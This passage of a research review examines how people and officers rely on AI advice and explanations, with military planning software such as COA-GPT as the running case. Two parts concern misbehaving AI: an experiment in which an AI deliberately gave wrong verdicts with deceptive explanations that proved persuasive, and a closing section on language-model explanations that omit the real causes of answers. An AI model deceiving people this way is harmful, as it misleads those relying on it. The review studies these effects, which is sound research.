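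On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding highlights to explain the AI's answer made no significant difference (88 percent), and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the officer in the example. On the book reviews, it made them about 5 percent more accurate when the AI was wrong, which fits the lesson from DARPA's program that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to most readers, who then learned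 to rely on it less.

Confidence scores may have worked so well because participants could use them to tell which reviews needed more care. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them in the half where it was less confident. But the network's raw confidence was unreliable, so the researchers first had to correct the scores using other reviews with known answers. Nobody has a comparable collection of real battles for correcting an AI planner's confidence.

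The researchers also tried software that argued for two answers whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was uncertain, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly. The example at the start of this section counts every refusal of bad advice as a correct decision, but a commander who refuses a bad plan still has to find a good one, which is harder than doubting the first.

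### What the *Amidar* study measured

In their DARPA-funded study of the display for the *Amidar* agent, Druce and colleagues had 18 participants fill in questionnaires and predict how three agents would perform, but did not measure reliance. The display raised the ratings for acceptance and trust but hardly improved the predictions.

The evidence for higher trust is even weaker than it appears from the p-value of 0.058. The reported test statistic gives that value only if the test was one-sided, meaning it checked only for an increase. The usual two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction, would give about 0.12.

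The difference in acceptance is significant (p = 0.03), but the acceptance questions were about the display, not the agent. People rated whether the display was easy to use and whether it helped them understand how the agent would perform in different conditions. Those whose display had no explanations naturally gave it lower marks. Two of the eight trust questions were also about the display.

Participants did not have to act on an agent's advice, so the study can't show whether the display would have led them to rely on a good agent or reject a bad one.

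### A model with nothing hidden

These failures could have come from poor explanations. Highlighted words only approximate what a network did, and the arguments for the logic questions had nothing to do with how the AI chose its answers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) avoided this problem by using a model simple enough to print in full. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that added up amounts for features such as floor area and bathrooms. Some saw the whole formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for the typical apartments.

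In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of ten typical apartments and two unusual ones. Those given a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and made their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing their model's predictions. They were also slightly more confident in those predictions than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, but they did not follow them more closely. On typical apartments, everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price unchanged.

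The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, no matter how many bedrooms there were. People who saw the formula could have spotted this, but they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers invented this apartment, so it had no true price. The other odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real. People without a model priced it more accurately than people with one, and people who saw the model's formula did worse than those who saw only its prediction.

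A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave nearly the same results. The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the strange apartment, and the last two experiments support this. When people estimated every price before learning that there was a model, those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

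A staff that knows exactly how a planner weighs losses against speed could therefore still miss a feature of the current situation that makes the planner's advice wrong. A warning that the situation is unlike those the planner was trained on might help more than additional detail about its method. The *Amidar* display included a measure of this kind, though Druce and colleagues did not test it separately.

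### Thinking before looking

Asking people to form their own view before seeing an AI's advice has become a common remedy for overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI gave advice that was right about three-quarters of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

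Some workers had no AI. Some saw the advice and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a note on the AI's confidence. For the rest, the researchers used one of three methods to encourage thought. Workers had to make a decision before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The results for picking the right ingredient were:

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice after a prompt to think |
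|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its advice with an explanation got only 8 percent of the meals right, compared with nearly half for people who judged the same meals without the AI. The prompts to think reduced this harm but left much of it. They brought no overall gain, so they probably led people to reject some good advice too. The three methods didn't differ significantly, so a short wait may work about as well as a written first decision.

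These explanations did not prevent overreliance. The experiment is often cited as evidence against explanations, but it cannot show whether they caused the overreliance, because no group received advice without an explanation.

The workers' opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. Those who trusted the AI more, or were more eager to use it, tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An army that chose planning software by asking officers which version they liked could easily reject the one that best protected them from bad advice. The prompts also didn't help everyone equally. On a stricter measure, which required the best replacement as well as the right ingredient, only people who enjoy demanding thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

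### When checking is cheap

People may sensibly skip an explanation because checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants looked for which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Its explanation was a line drawn through the maze to that exit, and the line crossed a wall if the AI was wrong.

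In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could solve easily without the line, seeing it made no difference to how often they accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where following a line is far quicker than searching for a route, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits. The researchers had also expected an improvement in medium-sized mazes but didn't find one.

In the second experiment, the AI described the same route in words, such as "left, up, right." People accepted more wrong exits than with the drawn line, and about as many as with no explanation. Since the route was the same, the difference came from how hard it was to check. The third experiment made checking almost effortless by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The design has little practical use, because if software can detect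 its own illegal move, a person doesn't have to find it. But the result suggests that people act on errors they can see.

People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. A commander has much more at stake than the participants did but may be too rushed to check, so the time and effort of checking may matter more in a headquarters than in the mazes.

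*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) turns this into a general theory that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. In 24 of the 29 decision tasks it covers, the explanations did not allow such a check. In 21 of those 24, people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three, the team did better than either alone, but it also did so when the AI's advice came with a confidence score and no explanation. In the five tasks where the explanation did allow a check, such as trivia questions and mazes, the team always did better than either the person or the AI alone.

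The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Both had also worked on the experiment with beer and book reviews. The maze experiments are better evidence because they directly varied how hard it was to check.

If the theory is right, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than its advocates think. A legal path through a maze proves that the exit is correct, no matter how the software found it. Fok accepts that faithful explanations may still help people find faults in the software or judge whether it will work elsewhere.

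In a maze, a suggested route that crosses no wall proves the answer right, but one that crosses a wall doesn't prove it wrong, because another route might still reach the exit. A military staff, by contrast, can quickly discover that a plan depends on a ford that has washed away, and reject it, but no inspection can prove before the battle that a plan will succeed. Explanations that make plans easier to check can therefore help a staff catch some bad plans, but they help much less in recognizing a good one.

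### Approving a landing on Mars

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, studied a decision closer to approving a course of action. Their 180 participants, who needed no relevant experience, played a spacecraft commander deciding whether to approve or abort a probe's descent to Mars. They first decided using six charts of the proposed descent, with safe, risky and dangerous zones marked. Then they saw advice from an AI that was right 60 percent of the time and failed in particular weather, and decided again.

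One group of participants got a one-sentence explanation with the advice, for example that the heating looked risky. A second group instead saw information about the probe's position, the weather and the angle of entry before they looked at the charts. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. The fourth group made the right final decision about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the other groups.

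The theory of verification probably explains why the explanations worked here. Each one named two or three charts that the participant could look at. When the AI was wrong, the researchers made the explanation cite charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its advice, so a careful reader could catch the mistake. An AI planner that is wrong can't be expected to cite evidence against its own plan.

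The background information was as useful as the explanations, and people who saw it were better at identifying the conditions in which the AI failed. People who saw only an explanation were somewhat more likely to change their decision to match the AI's. This comparison is less reliable than it appears, because the results for background information and for neither aid came from the researchers' earlier experiments. Still, an army could easily apply the idea without having to explain the network, because a staff that completes its own mission analysis before opening the planner already has much of the relevant background.

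### Does an explanation act as a sign of competence?

Helpful explanations work by letting people verify the AI's advice. One common view is that other explanations lead people to accept wrong advice because people treat the presence of an explanation as evidence that the software is competent, without examining its content. Buçinca and colleagues favor this view, and Fok cites research in which explanations increased trust regardless of their quality.

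The mere presence of an explanation can't fully account for why people rely on AI too much. The written directions in the maze experiments looked like explanations and were tedious to check, but they had no measurable effect on overreliance. On typical apartments, seeing the model's formula didn't make people follow the model more closely either. People who saw the formula did stay closer to the model's wrong price for the apartment with three bathrooms, but probably because the formula distracted them, since a note about the unusual apartment essentially removed the difference.

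The content of an explanation seems to matter even when people can't verify it. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the explanations that increased acceptance of wrong answers gave reasons to believe them, such as a sentence of praise in a review that was negative overall, whereas a list of turns in a maze gives no such reason. A plausible argument for one side may impress people more than the mere existence of an explanation.

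An experiment with an early language model, GPT-3, fits this reading. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements. An AI then told them whether each statement was true or false, and they could change their rating. About half of its verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

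An AI's wrong verdicts on headlines changed people's beliefs more when they came with a reason. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Scoring higher on a test of reflective thinking or trusting AI less didn't reliably protect people. But explanations were less convincing when the reason didn't logically support the verdict, so people were paying some attention to the content.

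The researchers had selected the most coherent explanations, so the results show the effect of polished deception, not of a typical system's output. The trivia half of the experiment also calls for caution. One example printed in the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. Different participants rated the headlines, which are a separate set.

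A fluent but one-sided explanation may be more dangerous to a staff than no explanation. Suppose an AI planner recommends the forest trail and adds that the trees hide the battalion from the ridge. The staff can verify this in minutes and may then feel it has checked the plan. But the explanation leaves out that the defenders have time to reinforce the bridge, which could still make the plan fail.

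### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. On tasks where people chose among fixed options, that shortfall was 0.27.

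The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same procedure for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
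| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are better at a task may also be better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, a staff will be worst at judging an AI planner's advice when the planner is much stronger than the staff, which is also when the advice is most valuable.

Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and machines. In almost all the experiments, the AI proposed a complete answer and a person made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone was 0.22, which was not significant.

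Their advice may be too broad. The analysis pooled explanations of every kind, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect whether explanations work better in some circumstances than in others. If most of the explanations didn't let people check the answer, as in Fok's table, the average could easily hide a real benefit from the few that did.

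## How do soldiers and officers respond to machine recommendations?

Most of the people in those experiments were online workers and students. Officers may defer to software more readily in the rush of an operation, or less readily because a mistake can kill someone. Legal scholars and ethicists mostly worry about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output over other evidence, rather than algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. Experiments with military participants have found less automation bias than these scholars feared, and the largest found clear aversion, but these experiments tested decisions about targets rather than plans. The experiments closest to planning asked people, many of them students, to choose between two plans for unmanned vehicles.

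### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel had to decide whether to approve strikes. The information about a strike came either from human intelligence officers or from software that replicated the interface and functions of a real AI system for recommending military targets.

Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers than from a machine. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause high collateral damage, but he gives no figures for it. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

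More detailed information eliminated the gap between the software and the human officers. According to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features had this effect and also promoted more thoughtful evaluations of the software's recommendations. In a summary under Schneier's post, a reader wrote that the extra information consisted of three pieces of source data and appeared only in the second experiment. If so, explained and unexplained advice were compared across two experiments, and other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the result.

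Equal approval rates for strikes proposed by officers and by software wouldn't show that the explanations improved anyone's judgment. In a hypothetical study, participants approve 60 percent of the strikes proposed by officers and 45 percent of those proposed by software. Explanations could close the gap by raising the second figure to 60, or by making participants more critical of every strike and lowering both figures to 40. Neither result would show whether participants had approved the right strikes.

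Shereshevsky reports whether participants approved recommendations, but not whether those decisions were correct. The study therefore shows that explanations can make officers as willing to act on a machine's advice as on a colleague's, which is an improvement only if the advice is reliable enough to justify it. To test whether explanations also help officers reject bad advice, researchers would need to include bad recommendations, such as a strike on a building the enemy left last week, and count how many participants refused them with and without the source data.

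The aversion may have been sensible. Participants had some idea of how intelligence officers are trained and who answers for their mistakes, but probably knew less about the software. When many civilians are at risk, wrongly approving a strike usually does more harm than wrongly refusing one, so extra caution toward an unfamiliar source is easy to defend.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did test people with wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets took a survey in which they classified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the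 same survey in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to get the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
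| Counted as rejecting the AI's right answer, as a share of trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two rates for following wrong advice differ because the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong. The lower rates are the mistakes divided by all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The adjusted rates cover only trials in which the AI was wrong, and control for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

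Guessing would produce about 50 percent correct answers, so many members of the public had probably not mastered the task and had good reason to take advice. This doesn't fully explain the difference, which remained after the adjustment for practice scores. The comparison may even understate the cadets' resistance, because any wrong advice can mislead someone whose first answer is correct, while the AI's wrong advice will often match a first answer that is already wrong, leaving nothing to change.

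Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and took the survey three years later, after AI tools had become familiar. The cadets' result also rests on only 20 mistakes. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that military training makes people defer to machines.

The finding on algorithm aversion is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. But they appear to have counted people who already agreed with the AI as rejecting its advice. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 of the easier trials, and the AI gave advice in about 44 percent of trials, or roughly 519 of these. The analysis includes 516, so it can't have left out the many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

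Many of the trials that Kahn and colleagues counted as aversion were probably ones in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. The AI was right in about half of the 516 trials, or 258, and the researchers counted 229 of those as aversion, which would mean cadets rejected correct advice 89 percent of the time. But cadets who got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right would usually have given the right answer before the AI did, and so had no reason to change it. The researchers caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but that caution doesn't cover trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

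A better test of aversion is whether people respond differently to the same kind of advice from a person. The cadets showed no aversion by this test. They changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases after advice from the AI and 6.1 percent after advice from a human analyst, a difference that was not significant. The Israeli participants may have reacted more strongly to the source because they were approving strikes that could kill civilians, while the cadets were classifying pictures in a survey for a tiny amount of course credit.

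Cadets changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response was reasonable, but the description did not predict accuracy in this experiment, because both kinds of adviser were right about half the time. An officer who relies on the words "extensively tested" still needs someone to check that the testing took place and covered the situation at hand.

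### Australian cadets and labels on a screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI input made no detectable difference. In August and September 2024, they had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past the soldiers. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

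Dobos and colleagues showed trainees clips of a stranger carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. Some clips had labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The other clips had no labels. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels significantly affected how often the trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied on their own eyes.

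In the first series of clips, the trainees' accuracy depended heavily on what the stranger carried. If the researchers' statistical model is a standard logistic one, its estimates for the clearer clips work out to about 93 percent right decisions when he had a rifle and only 29 percent when he had a camera, which means the trainees often shot at someone they should have spared. The results show no significant benefit from correctly labeling the camera, even though such a label should have helped them.

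The labels may still have had an effect. In the clearer clips of the second series, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 0.39. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.2, which includes both some harm and a large benefit. With 81 people making 12 decisions each, the study could have missed a useful effect.

The labels were also unusually weak advice. They named objects but did not recommend whether to shoot. The researchers had told the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees could see the stranger for themselves. A commander who receives a plan for tomorrow's attack cannot see what will happen, so the study is weak evidence about whether commanders would ignore a machine-generated plan.

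### What senior officers say they would trust

Studies of older officers have mainly been surveys. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions, such as those in an international crisis. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a description at once and estimates how much each feature affects people's answers.

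The officers trusted AI more when it served a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, and left people some control. Outside regulation also raised their trust, particularly if it was international. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that this contradicts earlier claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

Lushenko's survey shows that officers have conditions for trusting AI. But he defines trust as a decision to use a technology, and the officers were only answering questions about hypothetical systems. An officer may sincerely name human control as a condition and still approve a machine's plan after a glance when the staff is tired. Lushenko also notes that trust can be partly a performance. People may adopt AI because they see others doing so, or because their leaders expect it.

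Risk also seems to affect how soldiers respond to machines other than planning software. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes research published in 2017 by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Some people, especially drone operators, disputed the findings. The preference resembles the Israeli participants' greater reluctance when civilians were at risk, although a drone, unlike planning software, has a human pilot on the ground.

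### Choosing between two plans for unmanned vehicles

A commander approving a COA has to choose between plans, which none of these studies asked anyone to do. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* reports a test of a small version of that choice. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a series of missions, and for each mission a software agent proposed a preferred plan and an alternative. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency, which differed in how much the display revealed about the agent and its reasoning.

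The usual guide for such displays is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which has three levels. The first shows the agent's goals and planned actions, so a bridge planner might display "seize the bridge by the forest trail." The second adds the agent's reasoning, such as that the trail scores better on losses. The third adds the predicted outcome, such as the battalion arriving at noon, with a stated margin of error.

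*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports tests of two displays based on this model, one for infantry working with a ground robot and one for a person managing a team of robotic vehicles. When the displays revealed more, human-agent teams performed better and people adjusted their trust more appropriately. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding information about uncertainty did not raise trust further. This is not necessarily a failure, because accurate information about uncertainty should sometimes lower trust. Participants' ratings of their own workload also suggested that more transparency does not necessarily increase it.

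These results seem more favorable than Turek's lesson from DARPA's program that interpreting explanations takes effort and can hurt performance. However, the vehicle displays covered only a few quantities, which people needed for the task anyway. Explaining a plan with hundreds of actions while keeping workload down would be much harder.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review of transparency research, found that people had to respond to an agent's proposals in only six of the studies it covered (35 percent). In two of them, the agent suggested how to defend a base with land, sea and air vehicles. In others, people chose a vehicle for a search, checked a drone's mission plan for broken rules, or accepted or rejected advice on air traffic.

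A more recent experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, separated transparency from confidence. Participants chose the best vehicle for each mission by considering capabilities such as fuel consumption, the importance of each capability, and conditions that affected it. A program recommended Plan A, which was the right choice 75 percent of the time. Otherwise, the right choice was Plan B.

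The low-transparency display showed the weight the program gave each capability. The high-transparency display also showed how the program had made its calculations. Every participant used both displays, and some also saw information about the program's confidence. Greater transparency made people more accurate in their use of the program's advice, but the confidence information did not.

Accuracy here includes both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Anyone who always chose Plan A would be right in 75 percent of missions, so people improve on the program only if they are right more often than that.

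*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which tests displays that users can adjust, reports that high transparency had a benefit of 0.43 standard deviations over low transparency in earlier experiments, which is conventionally between a small and a medium effect. That would be a worthwhile gain for a display, but users would still make many wrong choices.

Transparency probably helped because participants could see the capabilities and conditions and check whether the program had misjudged one. A confidence score might warn them to look more closely, as it seems to have done for the people who rated beer reviews, but it gives them nothing to check. This agrees with Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

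The task in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* leaves out much of what makes a military plan hard to judge. In the study, 193 students and other volunteers each completed 120 missions with vehicles much like those in the confidence experiment. Every mission came with a statement, but the researchers included it only to make the task look realistic. It had no bearing on which vehicle was best, whereas for a commander the purpose of the mission largely determines which plan is best.

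Participants chose between only two vehicles, so anyone who recognized a bad recommendation also knew the right answer. But a commander who rejects the forest trail may find that the road is worse. The vehicles also didn't face an enemy who could respond to the choice. The experiments are good evidence that people can use a clear explanation of a calculation to correct it, but they don't show that a staff could correct a learned policy whose calculation nobody can explain this way.

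### Quick approvals in real operations

Reports from recent wars seem to conflict with the caution soldiers showed in experiments. Lavender, an Israeli system, gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post, mentions reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

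Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the important decision about reliance before any operator looked at a name. An operator applying those levels may be skeptical of the software and still approve most of its recommendations.

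American operations have also been fast. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran, partly thanks to AI. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once and prepare targets in advance, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision.

Quick approval and algorithm aversion can also exist together. Aversion means that people approve advice less often when it comes from software than when it comes from a person, however long they take to decide. An officer might spend half a minute on each recommendation and approve 70 percent of a colleague's but 50 percent of the software's.

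Officers can approve a smaller share of recommendations and still approve more targets if the number of recommendations rises enough. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80 percent of the human-found targets, they would approve 80 a year. If they distrusted the software and approved only 20 percent of its targets, they would still approve 3,650 a year. A single team working around the clock would have less than half an hour for each AI-generated target, compared with more than three days under the old process.

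He considers this growth in volume a deeper risk than automation bias. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Software loosens that limit, even if it makes no mistakes and users examine every recommendation.

People can be averse to a machine's advice only if they know it came from a machine. Researchers in the Israeli and West Point experiments identified the source of the advice, but the NZ Herald reports that Israeli military leaders received intelligence reports that did not indicate whether human analysts or AI had produced the material. Some officers had long worried that the technology, which speeds up decisions, concealed underlying flaws.

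Experience with a system may change behavior too. The West Point cadets saw 10 aircraft and the Australian trainees saw 12 clips, so neither group had time to get used to software that was almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 500 good recommendations may barely look at the next one. The cadets and trainees also knew researchers were recording their choices, which may have made them more careful.

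Skepticism can also cause harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

A commander approves far fewer plans than an operator approves targets, so volume should be less of a problem in planning. But a staff could easily hide the source of a plan. If officers take a machine's proposal for the forest trail, redraw it on their own map and brief it in the usual format, the commander will probably judge it as the work of people she knows. She can scrutinize the machine's contribution as closely as she thinks necessary only if the staff marks which parts came from the software and which officers have checked.

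## Can the reasons written by language models be trusted?

A planner trained by deep reinforcement learning gives a commander moves and a score. A planner built on a language model also writes a paragraph explaining why its plan should work, which looks like what the Army has always asked of a staff. Officers can check many of the statements in that paragraph, but experiments have found that language models' explanations often leave out factors that influenced their answers.

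### What COA-GPT has to explain

COA-GPT, the US Army's experimental language-model planner, receives mission details as text, and one version also receives a map image. Goecks and Waytowich gave the model a template for each plan, starting with an overview that must describe the strategy and explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. These are four of the five tests a staff uses to screen a plan. The instructions cover the fifth, completeness, with a rule that every friendly unit must get a command.

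COA-GPT's template has the model explain why its plan is feasible, while a staff would ask whether it is, so a bad plan is likely to come with an argument in its favor. The template also has the model explain how the plan differs from others, but this explanation can be even less meaningful because the researchers' standard request is for only one plan.

The overview can also describe things the orders don't contain. In the paper's sample plan, the overview describes a force that secures crossings at several points and then makes a concentrated attack on the objective. But each unit gets only one order, which can send it either to a point, fighting whatever it meets on the way, or against a particular enemy unit. An officer who read only the overview would expect an operation in two phases, but no order can make a unit wait at the bridge for the others.

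Goecks and Waytowich tested how COA-GPT responds to a commander's typed feedback by giving it the same two instructions every time. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The second was to send only the scouts to the northern bridge and split the other ground units into two groups that would advance on the enemy's artillery.

Each version of COA-GPT generated five plans, and each plan was simulated ten times. Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than every deep reinforcement learning planner in the comparison. One of those planners had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, while COA-GPT had no training on the scenario. After feedback, the best version scored within 3.4 percent of a human expert who controlled the units with a mouse and keyboard. The enemy was undemanding, since it defended fixed positions and flew one fixed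 patrol.

All these scores measure the plans. Nobody in the experiment had to use an overview to decide whether a plan was good, so the experiment did not test whether the reasons were accurate or helpful.

The Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, part of its largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. According to an Army news release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the software could shorten planning from days or hours to seconds. Leaders at several levels can now sketch their intent for the software on a shared map, which should make it easier to instruct. The release describes no comparable feature for explaining a plan to them, and it reports no test results.

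Industry makes similar claims about speed. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement, credits AI agents with a 36 percent cut in planning time and cites Thunderforge, a US military project at the Pacific and European commands. It doesn't explain what was timed or what the baseline was.

### A trial of an assistant that answers questions

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) presented *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* at I/ITSEC, a conference on military training and simulation. They tested a language-model assistant on ten employees of CAE, the simulation company that built it. None had military experience. Each participant protected a simulated industrial site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Five threats appeared one after another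 in the quiet version, and 14 in the busy version, some at the same time. The assistant suggested the next step, gave its reasons on request and answered typed questions.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated, quiet version | 100% | 96% |
| Threats investigated, busy version | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved, quiet version | 80% | 76% |
| Threats resolved, busy version | 42% | 41% |

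The assistant made a significant difference only to how many threats people investigated in the busy version. People with the assistant investigated about nine of the 14 threats, compared with about 12 for people without it. This may be because the assistant drew their attention away from the simulation. Eye tracking showed that in the busy version, participants looked at the assistant for about 92 seconds and watched the simulation for 74 seconds less. They could question the assistant, but typed only about one question of their own per session.

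Trust in the assistant averaged 70 points, apparently out of 100, in the quiet version and 52.5 in the busy one. The drop may have been sensible, because the assistant did the most harm when participants were busiest. But Price and colleagues did not measure how often participants followed its suggestions, or compare it with an assistant that gave no reasons. The trial suggests that the time spent reading can be a problem, but a sample of ten novices is too small to support many other conclusions.

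The assistant's design also shows how the reason given for a recommendation can differ from its actual basis. One language model wrote an overall plan at the start, a second turned it into next steps, and a third answered participants' questions. The third model therefore had to explain suggestions it had not made. It could read what the other two had written but had no access to the calculations behind it. The first model had also received a list of every threat in the scenario, including future ones. It could have kept the armed unit back because of an attack due in five minutes, and the participant might have read an explanation based only on the current situation.

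### Why a written reason may not be the cause

In an October 2025 podcast, Jeff Druce, who led the *Amidar* and CAMEL work, said of machine-generated COAs that "under the hood, you don't know what the reasoning process was" (JED, *FTCN Replay*, 2025). He argued that a person meant to stay in control needs some way to examine that process. Readable prose from a language model is not enough to provide that.

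A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, calculating each piece from all the text before it. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* retells a thought experiment from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, in which a person working on a problem at a whiteboard loses all memory every ten seconds and can leave one word on the board each time. The words help solve the problem because each new attempt starts from them, but they don't record the thinking in between.

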